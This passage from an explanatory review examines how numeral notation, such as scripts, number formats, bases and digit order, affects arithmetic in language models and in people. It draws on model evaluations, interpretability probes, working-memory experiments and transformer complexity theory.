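The large models could usually read the digits. When asked only to convert numbers into Hindu-Arabic digits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes in 18 of the 20 scripts. The models seem to struggle when they must read an unfamiliar script, calculate, and write the result in that script, all without intermediate steps. Writing out the steps might therefore help a lot, but Reddy and colleagues did not test this.

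To estimate how familiar each script was, they counted digits in samples from four large collections of training text. They also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the script from those of the operation, the prompt and the number of tokens per digit. It expresses each effect as a change in the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. These are the results for some of the scripts:

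| Script | Share of digits in training text | Odds of a correct answer, relative to Hindu-Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu-Arabic | 72.4% | 1 |
| Perso-Arabic | 12.2% | 0.28 |
| Devanagari (used for Hindi) | 9.1% | 0.14 |
| Bengali | 1.4% | 0.11 |
| Chinese | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Kannada | 0.2% | 0.13 |
| Tamil | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Lao | 0.002% | 0.06 |

Models tend to do worse on rarer scripts, as the familiarity explanation predicts, but the size of the penalty does not closely follow rarity. Kannada digits are about 45 times rarer than Devanagari digits, yet the penalty is almost the same. The Chinese problems used traditional numerals, which contain words for hundreds, thousands and ten thousands. These numerals change the structure of the number as well as its symbols, so the large penalty for Chinese may not come from unfamiliarity alone.

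Tokenization also affects accuracy. Many tokenizers split a rare digit into several tokens, and each extra token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. The script penalties in the table remain after controlling for tokens per digit. The analysis leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro and five scripts because accuracy was too low to estimate their effects.

Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference. Writing the word for the operation in a matching language and listing which digit stands for which both helped. Reddy and colleagues conclude that such prompts can greatly narrow the gap. In their statistical model, however, the most effective prompt combined the list with instructions in the matching language and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.8, while even the mildest script penalty in the table divides those odds by more than 3.

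### Commas, points and spaces

Reddy and colleagues also kept the familiar digits and changed only the punctuation. Countries differ in how they mark decimals and group digits, and the researchers compared six styles:

| Example | Share of formatted numbers in training text | Odds of a correct answer, relative to the first style |
|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 1 |
| 922.436,38 | 6.6% | 0.10 |
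| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 0.23 |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 0.37 |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 0.28 |
| 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | 0.26 |

If a model solved 80% of a set of problems in the first style, an odds ratio of 0.10 would mean it solved about 29% in the second.

Here too, rarity explains only part of the result. The style with apostrophes is the rarest, but the model does much worse with the second style, which swaps the comma and the point, probably because it has already learned other meanings for the swapped marks. In this style 4.359 means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, while in the most common style it is a little over four. The researchers also found that much of the training text with digits grouped by points consists of internet addresses, which are not used in arithmetic. A familiar symbol with a conflicting meaning may therefore do more harm than an unfamiliar one.

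Performance dropped most when the model had to write its answer in the same format as the question. When Reddy and colleagues accepted answers in any format, most models handled the formatted numbers reasonably well. Describing the format in the prompt barely helped, but including two solved examples raised performance by 20–60%. Evidently, the models could do much of the arithmetic but needed examples of the expected answer format.

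Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and did badly with formatted numbers in general. It was also the least accurate of the large models in other scripts. Reddy and colleagues point out that it is the only one of the four known to make each digit a token, and suggest that this contributed. But networks trained under controlled conditions learned arithmetic better with single-digit tokens, so some other difference between the models is at least as likely to be the cause. Solved examples removed nearly all of Gemini's formatting errors.

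### Arithmetic in other bases

Changing the base changes the arithmetic as well as how the numbers look. The sum 35 + 48 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 leaves 4 after carrying a nine. But the method is the same, so someone who understands it should be able to use it in either base.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models had learned a general method or one tied to familiar conditions. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. To check that a model understood the instruction, they also asked it which number comes next in that base. For example, 20 comes after 18 in base 9. Arithmetic was one of 11 tasks with altered rules. The models mostly did better than chance under the new rules but clearly worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models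 had some general skill but also relied on procedures that did not transfer.

Short problems in non-decimal bases soon became easy. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested four OpenAI models on such problems. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every one, even when random tokens replaced the symbols.

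Smaller models still showed a gap between bases when the numbers were longer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight open models that write out their reasoning and have 1.5 to 120 billion parameters. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. The base 7 prompt explained how to carry. Every model solved every decimal addition at least once. On average, the models failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the base 7 multiplications, a larger share than for decimal multiplication or base 7 addition.

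Familiarity is a more plausible explanation for most of the gap than any difficulty in base 7 itself. Base 7 has a smaller multiplication table than decimal, and numbers with the same count of digits have smaller values. Carries travel a little further in base 7 addition, because one random column in seven passes on an incoming carry, compared with one in ten in decimal. Some attempts may also have been cut off at the 10,240-token limit, since the models wrote 7,391 tokens on average for a base 7 multiplication.

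Repeated attempts show that a model can be capable of a method without applying it reliably. The smallest model solved only 8% of three-digit base 7 additions on its first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. Repeated attempts also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on six-digit base 7 multiplication from 14% to 84%. But the smallest model never solved a base 7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

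### Mistakes in ordinary decimal addition

Familiar notation doesn't guarantee correct answers. Bie and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on long addition without written working, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake made up most of the errors in every model. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 352 + 243, this could give 3763, which is 3520 + 243. The researchers counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

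The other is what they call a close carry error, in which the model carries from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. For 352 + 243, where the tens column sums to 9, it would write 695 instead of 595.

Together, these two kinds of mistake explain 92% of the errors made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those by GPT-5. For the other three models without tools, they explain between 56% and 78%. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. About one column in five sums to 9 or 10, so a 75-digit problem has about 15 borderline columns. If a model had a 2% risk of error at each, it would get 74% of such problems right.

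The misalignments depend on how the model groups digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which seem to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, typically shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. However, models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, perhaps because they have more tokens to line up.

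Small networks trained from scratch also have trouble matching digits by place value and anticipating carries. Here, large models have trouble with both even in the most familiar notation, so unfamiliar notation can't be the cause. Unfamiliar length might be part of the cause, because sums of 50-digit numbers are rare in human text.

Tools remove most of the difficulty. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers, and it was the only system tested whose accuracy did not drop substantially as the numbers got longer. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Written working also seems to help, since the models in the base 7 study solved every decimal addition of up to ten digits at least once in 32 attempts. But that study used different models and much shorter numbers, and a model that is right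 once in 32 attempts can still be unreliable.

### Reading digits from a model's vectors

If a model has learned to handle decimal numbers in particular, its internal vectors may reflect this. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single incorrect digit. A model that worked with approximate amounts would more often be off by 1 or 2.

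They then trained probes to recover each digit of a number from the model's internal vectors. Their probes place the digits of base b evenly around a circle, with digit t at the point

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)).

For each digit position, Levy and Geva trained a probe to map the model's vector to a point whose angle on a circle gives the digit. On this circle 9 is next to 0, as it is when counting. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

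In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was much lower in other bases, typically no more than 20%, although base 5 did somewhat better than most. Placing all the numbers on a single circle, without splitting them into digits, worked less than 1% of the time.

Probes can also succeed on untrained networks, as the Collatz experiments showed, so Llama provides stronger evidence than Mistral. Mistral reads one decimal digit at a time, so its input already contains the separate digits. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, and those tokens start out with random vectors that contain no information about their digits. It must have learned from its training text that 375 and 325 share two digits.

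To test whether the model uses this information, Levy and Geva gave it problems like 375 + 0 and altered its vector for the number partway through the computation. Flipping the vector along the two directions that a digit's probe reads should add 5 to that digit modulo 10, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably stores the number in other ways too.

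### Where the base-ten pattern comes from

Levy and Geva presume that base 10 comes from the training data, but they did not test this. *Convergent Evolution* provides a more direct test, with probes that read the remainder of a number after division by some T. It applies them to the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. The score corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

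It is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. These are scores for four pretrained models:

| Model | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 3 | T = 7 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% | 99% | 100% | −4% | −9% | −7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% | −10% | −1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | −10% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 84% | 92% |

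As in Charton's GCD experiments, the easy cases are those where the last decimal digit determines the answer. But in DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the four models, almost every remainder is readable.

Earlier studies often looked for a weaker sign, a pattern in the embeddings that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and produces a spike in their frequency spectrum. *Convergent Evolution* found such spikes in every pretrained model it examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. A spike means that numbers with the same last digit have something in common on average, but they may still differ so much in other ways that no linear probe can sort them by last digit.

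To find out what makes the remainders readable, the researchers trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, changing how numbers appeared in it:

| Training condition | Score for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4% |
| No number could attend to another number | 45.0% |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Sequences of numbers taken from other documents | 28.8% |
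| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0% |

The spikes survived all these changes, but the readable remainders did not. A transformer apparently learns the remainders from the surrounding words and other nearby numbers. The architecture also matters, since an LSTM trained on the same text scored no better than chance until the researchers added direct connections that let information skip layers.

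Networks can learn the same features from arithmetic alone, without any human text. In networks trained only on base-10 addition, remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read from the internal representations. In networks trained in base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15. The numeral system in the training examples therefore determines which remainders a network learns to represent, and transformers have no built-in preference for base 10.

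The tokenizer affects these features because it determines what the network has to calculate for each token. With three-digit tokens, each answer token is the remainder when a sum, including any carry, is divided by 1000, which is a product of 2s and 5s. When the whole answer is one token, nothing in the task leads the network to compute these remainders.

Networks trained in base 16 developed no readable remainders. The researchers attribute this to 16 being a power of a single prime, so addition in base 16 doesn't split into independent smaller problems as it does in base 10 or 15. They did not test this explanation further. Such bases aren't necessarily hard to learn, since Charton's networks easily detected powers of 2 in base 2.

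What a model learns about numbers from text can also help it learn arithmetic later. When the researchers fine-tuned two of their web-text models on six- and nine-digit addition, the one trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. A pretrained model may therefore learn decimal addition quickly in part because it already has useful vectors for decimal numbers, which it would not have for a new notation.

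## What written notation does for people

Language models train on notation that people developed for their own use. If this notation helps people by making up for limited working memory and attention, they should make more mistakes when they can't see the numbers, especially in problems that require them to remember a lot. Psychologists have tested this prediction directly, mostly with addition.

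### Adding 367 and 128

Suppose someone hears the two numbers read aloud and adds them column by column, as on paper. This is what they have to remember after each step, and what they could write down instead:

| Step just finished | Held in mind without paper | Written down with paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the problem | 3 6 7 and 1 2 8 | both numbers, lined up in columns |
| Units: 7 + 8 = 15 | 3 6 and 1 2, the answer digit 5, the carry 1 | a 5 under the units, a small 1 above the tens |
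| Tens: 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 | 3 and 1, the answer digits 9 and 5 | a 9 to the left of the 5 |
| Hundreds: 3 + 1 = 4 | 4, 9 and 5 | a 4 to the left of the 9 |

Without paper, the person also has to reverse the digits of the answer, because they come out as 5, 9, 4 but the number is spoken as four hundred and ninety-five. On paper, a person can write the units digit first and still put it on the right, so the order of calculation doesn't have to match the order of reading.

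Someone adding 367 and 128 on paper still has to know that 7 + 8 is 15 and which column comes next. When adding in their heads, many people avoid the column method. They might go from 367 to 467, 487 and 495, while remembering the running total and the part of 128 they haven't added yet. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking studies, notes that people of all ages use various strategies, and that problems with a carry, such as 47 + 28, take longer than those without one.

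### When the numbers disappear

In 1978 the psychologist Graham Hitch reported that people do better at mental arithmetic when they have a written record of the problem. In *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, Furst and Hitch (2000) examined which part of working memory the record relieves. They gave 30 students pairs of three-digit numbers to add. The numbers vanished after four seconds for 18 of the students and stayed on the screen for the other 12. The students wrote the answer from the units to the hundreds, so they never had to remember its digits, but they couldn't make other notes.

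In some trials the students also had to repeat the word "the" once a second, or recite the alphabet from a random letter. Either task makes it hard to rehearse numbers silently. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| | Addition only | Repeating "the" | Reciting the alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers vanish | 16.0% | 32.4% | 31.7% |
| Numbers stay visible | 10.2% | 9.3% | 10.2% |

Talking doubled the error rate when the students had to remember the numbers and made no difference when they could see them. We would expect this if people keep a problem in mind by silently repeating it and don't need to when they can see it. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks in the table, because the groups were small and the difference in talking's effect between them was not statistically significant. But the effect may also be larger than it looks, because quick students could do part of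 the sum before the numbers vanished.

Students made many more mistakes when they had to carry. When the numbers disappeared from view and the students had no other task, they made no mistakes on problems without a carry, but got 22% wrong with one carry and 26% wrong with two. When they also had to talk, they got more than half of the two-carry problems wrong. The most common mistake that Furst and Hitch could identify was a forgotten carry, as in 245 + 162 = 307. Forgotten carries accounted for 23% of the wrong digits, and unneeded carries for 11%. Most of the wrong digits fit neither description.

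Carrying is still hard when the problem stays visible. In a second experiment, the numbers stayed on the screen, and the students had to alternate between letters and days of the week ("D, Friday, E, Saturday") while they added. This increased their errors, and they lost their place in the letters and days more often when a problem had more carries. In a third experiment, the extra time that carrying takes did not fully explain these lapses. Furst and Hitch suggest that carrying is hard because it interrupts a routine, so people have to stop themselves from moving straight to the next column. A small 1 above the tens column would store the carry, but the person would still have to remember to write it.

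Children also add better when they can see the numbers. In *Working memory and children's mental addition*, Adams and Hitch (1997) found that children aged 7 to 11 could add longer numbers when the numbers stayed visible.

There is less evidence here on attention. *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* (2016) describes how people adding digits scattered across a page have to keep track of both the running total and which digits they have already added, and decide where to look next. As its title indicates, interacting with the numbers made up for some of the loss in performance when people's working memory was strained. A column of figures helps in a similar way, because the figures above the one being added are already in the total.

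### What is on the page and what is in the head

These experiments compare having a written problem with not having one, rather than comparing different notations. To compare notations, we need to know how much of a number's meaning a reader can see in each one and how much they have to remember.

Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, argue that every numeral system divides information between the page and the reader's mind. Their 1995 article, *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, analyses these systems at four levels: how many dimensions a numeral has, how the system shows each dimension, which base it uses and what its symbols look like.

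A reader can find the value of the tally III by counting its marks. The digit 3 has no marks to count, so the reader has to remember its value. In 300, the reader still has to remember the value of the 3 but can see its place. A decimal numeral therefore has two dimensions, one shown by the shape of each digit and the other by its position.

How easy a task is depends partly on what the notation makes visible. A reader can tell that 367 is larger than 94 without knowing what any of the digits mean, because it is longer. Roman numerals don't allow this. In the older style that writes four as IIII, 94 (LXXXXIIII) is longer than 367 (CCCLXVII). When two decimal numbers have the same length, the reader also needs the digit values. Zhang and Wang's *The Integration of Internal and External Information in Numerical Tasks* describes several ways to compare two such numbers, including digit by digit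 or with the tens and units compared at the same time.

### Roman and decimal arithmetic

People often assume that Roman numerals are hopeless for calculation, but it depends on the operation. De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, list them in the older style, without subtractive forms such as IV, and in this style addition is simple. To add 128 and 367, a person puts all the symbols together and sorts them:

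CXXVIII + CCCLXVII → CCCC L XXX VV IIIII

They then trade groups for larger symbols. Five I's make a V, which brings the total to three V's, and two of these make an X. The result is CCCCLXXXXV, or 495. This method also involves a carry, but it stays on the page as an extra symbol.

This method needs no addition table. For numbers in the hundreds or low thousands, six trading rules are enough (five I's for a V, two V's for an X, and so on), whereas decimal addition uses the sums of 100 pairs of digits. But the Roman method takes more writing, with 15 symbols for the two numbers instead of six decimal digits, and a row of identical strokes is easy to miscount.

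Decimal notation requires people to memorize more than Roman numerals do, but it takes far fewer steps, and the saving is much larger for multiplication than for addition. For 28 × 36, the decimal method needs four products of single digits. The most direct Roman method multiplies each of the six symbols in XXVIII by each of the five in XXXVI, which makes 30 products to write down and add up. Grouping the repeated symbols would reduce this number, but then the person has to multiply by the size of each group.

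*Decade effects in mental addition* (Neth and Payne, 2025) cites several theoretical comparisons of the two systems, which all broadly conclude that each notation makes some parts of a calculation easier and constrains others. The paper's own experiments show that notation also matters when people calculate in their heads.

Neth and Payne showed 21 students lists of four to six single digits, one digit at a time, and had them keep a running total and enter it at the end. In some lists, one step landed exactly on a round number, as in 15 + 5. The students got 17.1% of these lists wrong, compared with 23.3% of lists with no such step, although the two kinds of list had nearly the same average length and total. When the students could see two digits at once and choose which to add first, they tended to pick an order that took advantage of round totals.

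The students seem to have been calculating with decimal numerals in their minds, even though nobody wrote down the running total. Twenty is a round number in base 10, but in base 8 it would be written 24, and the nearby round totals would be sixteen and twenty-four. This suggests that notation does more than store information outside the head. In an even more striking example from earlier research, skilled abacus users who calculate without an abacus make the mistakes they would make by misplacing a bead.

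Round numbers may be easier because they leave only one non-zero digit to deal with in the next step. But they are also more common than other numbers of similar size, and people probably practise sums that make ten more than any others. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Reading a formula by eye

The reader of a formula also has to work out which parts belong together. *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?* (Landy and Goldstone, 2007) found that spacing strongly affects how people do this, even though the rule that multiplication comes before addition determines the grouping from the order of the symbols alone.

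They asked students to judge whether equations like this one are true for all values of the letters:

a + b × c + d = c + d × a + b

The equation a + b × c + d = c + d × a + b is not true in general, because the left side multiplies b by c and the right side multiplies d by a. But a student who adds first would read it as (a + b) × (c + d) = (c + d) × (a + b) and accept it. In other equations, this mistake about precedence would not change the student's answer.

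Landy and Goldstone then changed the spacing between symbols. In some equations it matched the order of operations, as in a + b×c + d, and in others it suggested the wrong grouping, as in a+b × c+d. When precedence affected the correct answer, the 44 students in the analysis were right 93.7% of the time with helpful spacing and about 55% of the time with misleading spacing, where guessing would give 50%. When precedence made no difference, accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

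The students knew the rule, the instructions reminded them of it, and they saw after every answer whether they had been right. Each equation stayed on the screen until they answered, so forgetting the symbols can't explain the result either. Unusual spacing wasn't confusing in general, since students did better with exaggerated but helpful spacing than with even spacing. The effect also wasn't limited to a few students with an odd strategy, because 43 of the 44 did better with helpful spacing.

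The students might have taken the gaps as a kind of bracket, so in another experiment Landy and Goldstone left the spacing alone and replaced the letters with bracketed terms, some of which looked alike. Students were more likely to group terms next to a plus sign when those terms looked similar. The effect was weaker than that of spacing, but it is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about brackets. When the similarity supported the rule, 18 students did better and 5 did worse.

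When people write arithmetic by hand, they leave less space around a multiplication sign than around a plus sign, and more still around an equals sign. Landy and Goldstone (2007) argue from such handwriting that formal notations are "a kind of diagram". People parse expressions partly by eye, which helps as long as the layout matches the order of operations. This help is different from extra memory, and it depends on details, such as spacing, that the formal definition of infix notation leaves out.

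### Why a notation survives

Decimal numerals were slow to replace Roman ones in Europe, which makes it harder to conclude that they did so because they suit the human mind better. According to *Roman and "Arabic" Numerals*, Europeans knew of the Hindu-Arabic system by the year 1000, but at first it made little difference to their use of Roman numerals. Leonardo of Pisa, now called Fibonacci, published his book explaining the system in 1202, but bookkeepers still preferred Roman numerals until the sixteenth century.

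The delay may be partly because people didn't need numerals to calculate. Bruderer, in *How Did the Romans Calculate?*, writes that no known document describes how the Romans worked with their number symbols, although their engineers and merchants must have calculated somehow. The abacus is an obvious candidate. A page with the same title from the Canadian mathematics institute PIMS notes that Europeans used counting boards for a long time. If a merchant keeps the intermediate results on the board and writes down only the answer, it hardly matters that the numerals are awkward to multiply.

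Writing materials also affected how people calculated. The PIMS page points out that pen and paper, unlike a board, leave a record that someone can check for errors. But false starts leave ugly erasures, so people had to follow strict procedures. Some features of the school method may therefore suit ink and paper as much as working memory.

Schools and trade then give people reasons to keep whatever notation is already in use. Children learn the numerals their teachers know, and merchants need numerals that customers and tax collectors can read. These pressures would preserve a notation even if another were slightly easier to think with. The experiments on memory are good evidence that written numbers help people calculate, but they can't show how much this contributed to the success of one numeral system over another.

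### Skilled use and learning

Most of these studies tested adults who had used decimal numbers and ordinary algebra since childhood, whereas the experiments on small transformers measured how many examples or training steps a network needs to learn a notation it has never seen. A notation could be easy to learn but slow to use, or the reverse.

Practice can also change which parts of a task are hard. Furst and Hitch cite evidence that long practice at addition makes carrying easier but has little effect on recalling number facts. An adult's difficulty with carrying is therefore a poor guide to a beginner's.

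Neth and Payne mention research which found that preschool children have better counting skills where number words show the base more clearly. In Mandarin, for example, the word for eleven is literally "ten one". But Mandarin-speaking and English-speaking children also differ in other ways, including how their families and schools teach them to count.

An experiment with an invented notation avoids some of this. In *How space guides interpretation of a novel mathematical system* (2007), Landy and Goldstone taught people two made-up operators and then had them discover which one took precedence. The participants had never used these operators before, although they still brought their reading habits. A similar test for numerals would involve teaching people addition in two unfamiliar systems and counting how many examples they needed to learn it in each.

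## Whether the bottlenecks belong to the network, the task or the training data

Written notation helps people because working memory is limited. It is tempting to extend this idea to transformers with an argument like this:

1. Changing the notation changes how well a transformer learns, although the mathematical content stays the same.
2. The change comes from limits on how the network processes information.
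3. Those limits differ from human ones.
4. Transformers therefore need different help from notation than people do.

Changing the base or digit order leaves the values the same but changes the function a transformer has to learn, because the transformer maps one string of symbols to another. In base 6, each digit of 3n + 1 depends on two neighbouring digits of n, while in base 8 it can depend on all the lower digits. Any learner that works with digits would face this difference, so a gap in performance between two notations doesn't by itself show a limit of the network.

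### Four questions about the cause

Four questions help to find out where an effect comes from:

- **Does it vanish with more or different training data?** If so, the network was able to learn the notation, and the original data did not teach it.
- **Does it move when the task changes?** If another task makes a different base or digit order the best one, the effect comes at least partly from the task.
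- **Does it move when the architecture or tokenizer changes?** If so, it depends on the design of the network.
- **Does it follow what pretraining made familiar?** This can't explain results from networks trained from scratch.

These are the answers for the main effects:

| Effect | Vanishes with data? | Moves with the task? | Moves with the architecture or tokenizer? | Follows familiarity? | Most likely source |
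|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, GCD | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Task and training data |
| Base, single Collatz step | Yes | Yes | No | No | Task, when data is scarce |
| Base, long Collatz step | Not so far | Yes | Not tested | No | Task and training process |
| Digit order, addition | Partly | Yes | Partly | In pretrained models | Task and fixed writing order |
| Place-value markers | At trained lengths | Partly | Yes | Partly | Position scheme |
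| Digits per token | For addition | Partly | Yes | Partly | Tokenizer |
| Infix, word problems | Not tested | Varies | Not tested | No | Unclear |
| Digits in rare scripts | Not tested | Not tested | Partly | Roughly | Pretraining text |

The task and the training data both affect accuracy on a single Collatz step. The arithmetic determines which bases are easy, but the difference between bases only shows when training integers are scarce. In a base 8 experiment, Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze a trained encoder and trained a new decoder on only 1,000 integers. The decoder reached 96% accuracy, compared with 27% on a frozen encoder with random parameters. With 50,000 integers, both encoders led to the same final accuracy, so what an encoder learns in a long training run can make up for missing examples but isn't needed when there are enough.

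The errors also suggest that bases can be hard for different reasons. When networks had slightly too few training integers, those using bases 8 and 16 were nearly perfect on even numbers but did worse on odd numbers the farther a carry could travel. In bases 12 and 24, where carries can't travel far, the errors were spread over both even and odd numbers. This may be because larger bases have more digit patterns for a small training set to cover, but Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed this only afterwards, so the explanation still needs its own test.

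Place-value markers are the clearest example of an effect that depends on the network's design, because they became unnecessary once the position scheme itself encoded each digit's place.

The long Collatz step is the hardest to classify. No change to the training data has closed the gap between bases, which might suggest that the network is the bottleneck. But networks in every base learned the same cases in the same order, which points to the task. Training also sometimes got stuck on an answer that was hard to improve gradually. Nobody has tried a very different architecture on this task.

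A "no" in the architecture column is weaker evidence than it looks. Transformers and recurrent networks had trouble with the same bases when learning the GCD, which suggests that the task is responsible. But both learn by gradient descent, which reduces the error through many small adjustments, and a weakness of that method would produce the same pattern. A comparison with people would help, but nobody seems to have taught people arithmetic in, say, bases 6 and 8 and counted the examples they needed.

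### What fits into one forward pass

The best candidate for a limit of the network's own is the fixed amount of computation it can do for each output token. Researchers study this limit by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are built from simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output, and roughly corresponds to the time it needs if all its gates can work in parallel. Three classes of problems are important here. In each, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n:

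| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | Fixed | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote |
| NC¹ | Grows with log n | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs |

Each class contains the one above it. TC⁰ is strictly larger than AC⁰, because AC⁰ circuits cannot take a majority vote over arbitrarily many inputs. Most researchers believe NC¹ is larger still, but according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), this remains unproved.

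Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC⁰. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and internal numbers with at most about log n bits of precision, where n is the input length. The result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might still solve harder problems when the inputs are short. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. They suggest that the limit comes from the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, and that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar limit.

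The limit is tighter if the precision stays fixed as the input grows. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that if such a transformer doesn't write out intermediate steps, it can solve only problems in AC⁰.

Adding two numbers fits even within AC⁰. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, show how a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it with the leading digit first. Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units. For column i, let p(i) be the nearest column, counting i itself and those to its right, whose digits sum to 10 or more. Let q(i) be the nearest whose digits sum to 8 or less. If there is no such column, set the value to −1. Then

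carry out of column i = 1 if p(i) > q(i), and 0 otherwise.

In 4999 + 5001, only the units column reaches 10 and no column sums to 8 or less, so p = 0 and q = −1 for the thousands column, and it produces a carry. In 4999 + 5000, every column sums to 9, so p and q are both −1 and there is no carry. The network can apply the rule to all columns at once, so longer numbers don't require more layers. With fixed precision, the size of the network's vectors has to grow with the square of the number of digits, but with logarithmic precision it can stay the same.

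The advantage of units-first order therefore can't come from an inability to represent the other order. It must come from what training finds easily.

The choice of base, by contrast, can change what a transformer can compute in one pass. In base 30, the last digit determines whether a number is even. In base 31, a number is even exactly when it has an even number of odd digits, and AC⁰ circuits can't check this for numbers of every length. A transformer with fixed precision would therefore fail on long enough numbers in base 31 but not in base 30. But this can't explain the GCD results, because those numbers had at most five digits in base 31, and the same architecture learned the task well when trained on more small numbers. The theoretical limit also disappears with logarithmic precision. Li and colleagues report experiments in which a single layer was enough to tell odd counts from even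 ones.

### Problems that need written working

Evaluating a formula is harder than adding two numbers. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered formulas with brackets and the four basic operations, using arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number was a single token. They proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate such formulas of every length in one pass, unless its width grows faster than any power of the length. The proof assumes logarithmic precision and that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

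With written working, five layers and a fixed width are enough. The network carries out one operation at a time and copies the rest:

2 + 3 × (5 + 2) = 2 + 3 × 7 = 2 + 21 = 23

In experiments, networks trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while networks trained on the intermediate steps learned the task. The proof concerns infix formulas, but prefix and postfix notation are unlikely to avoid the problem because they remove the brackets without changing the nesting.

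The amount of working also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), the number of steps may grow with the input length n. If it grows only like log n, the network gains very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help. *LED* (2026) cites a stricter result, that this many steps leave a transformer within the same class as before. If the number of steps grows in proportion to n, a transformer can do any task that can be done by reading a sequence once while remembering one of a fixed number of states. If it can grow like any power of n, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These positive results assume small changes to the standard architecture, including how it rescales its vectors.

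Column addition needs about one step per digit. When the answer is written units first, its digits serve as these steps, so reversing the digits gives the network some of the benefit of writing out intermediate steps without making the answer longer.

Limited numerical precision may be another bottleneck that belongs to the network. Feng, Yang and colleagues proved that a network with fixed precision must become impractically large to add ever-longer lists of numbers or multiply ever-longer numbers. They also trained networks with three and five layers in 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Accuracy stayed above 94% at both precisions when adding two numbers of up to 32 digits, but when adding three numbers, the 16-bit networks became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. The theorem doesn't predict this drop, because a network can add three numbers with two additions in a row, which takes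 a fixed number of layers. Here too, the networks may have failed to learn something they could represent.

### Why a possible computation can be hard to learn

The theory shows what some setting of the parameters can do, but training may never find that setting. Baeumel and colleagues offer one reason, which is that training doesn't directly reward everything a task requires. When a network writes the leading digit of a sum, training rewards only that digit, not the carries behind it. If the network gets the carries wrong in one case out of ten, training corrects the error only when it produces a wrong digit. When the network writes the units digit first, it never needs information that training doesn't yet reward.

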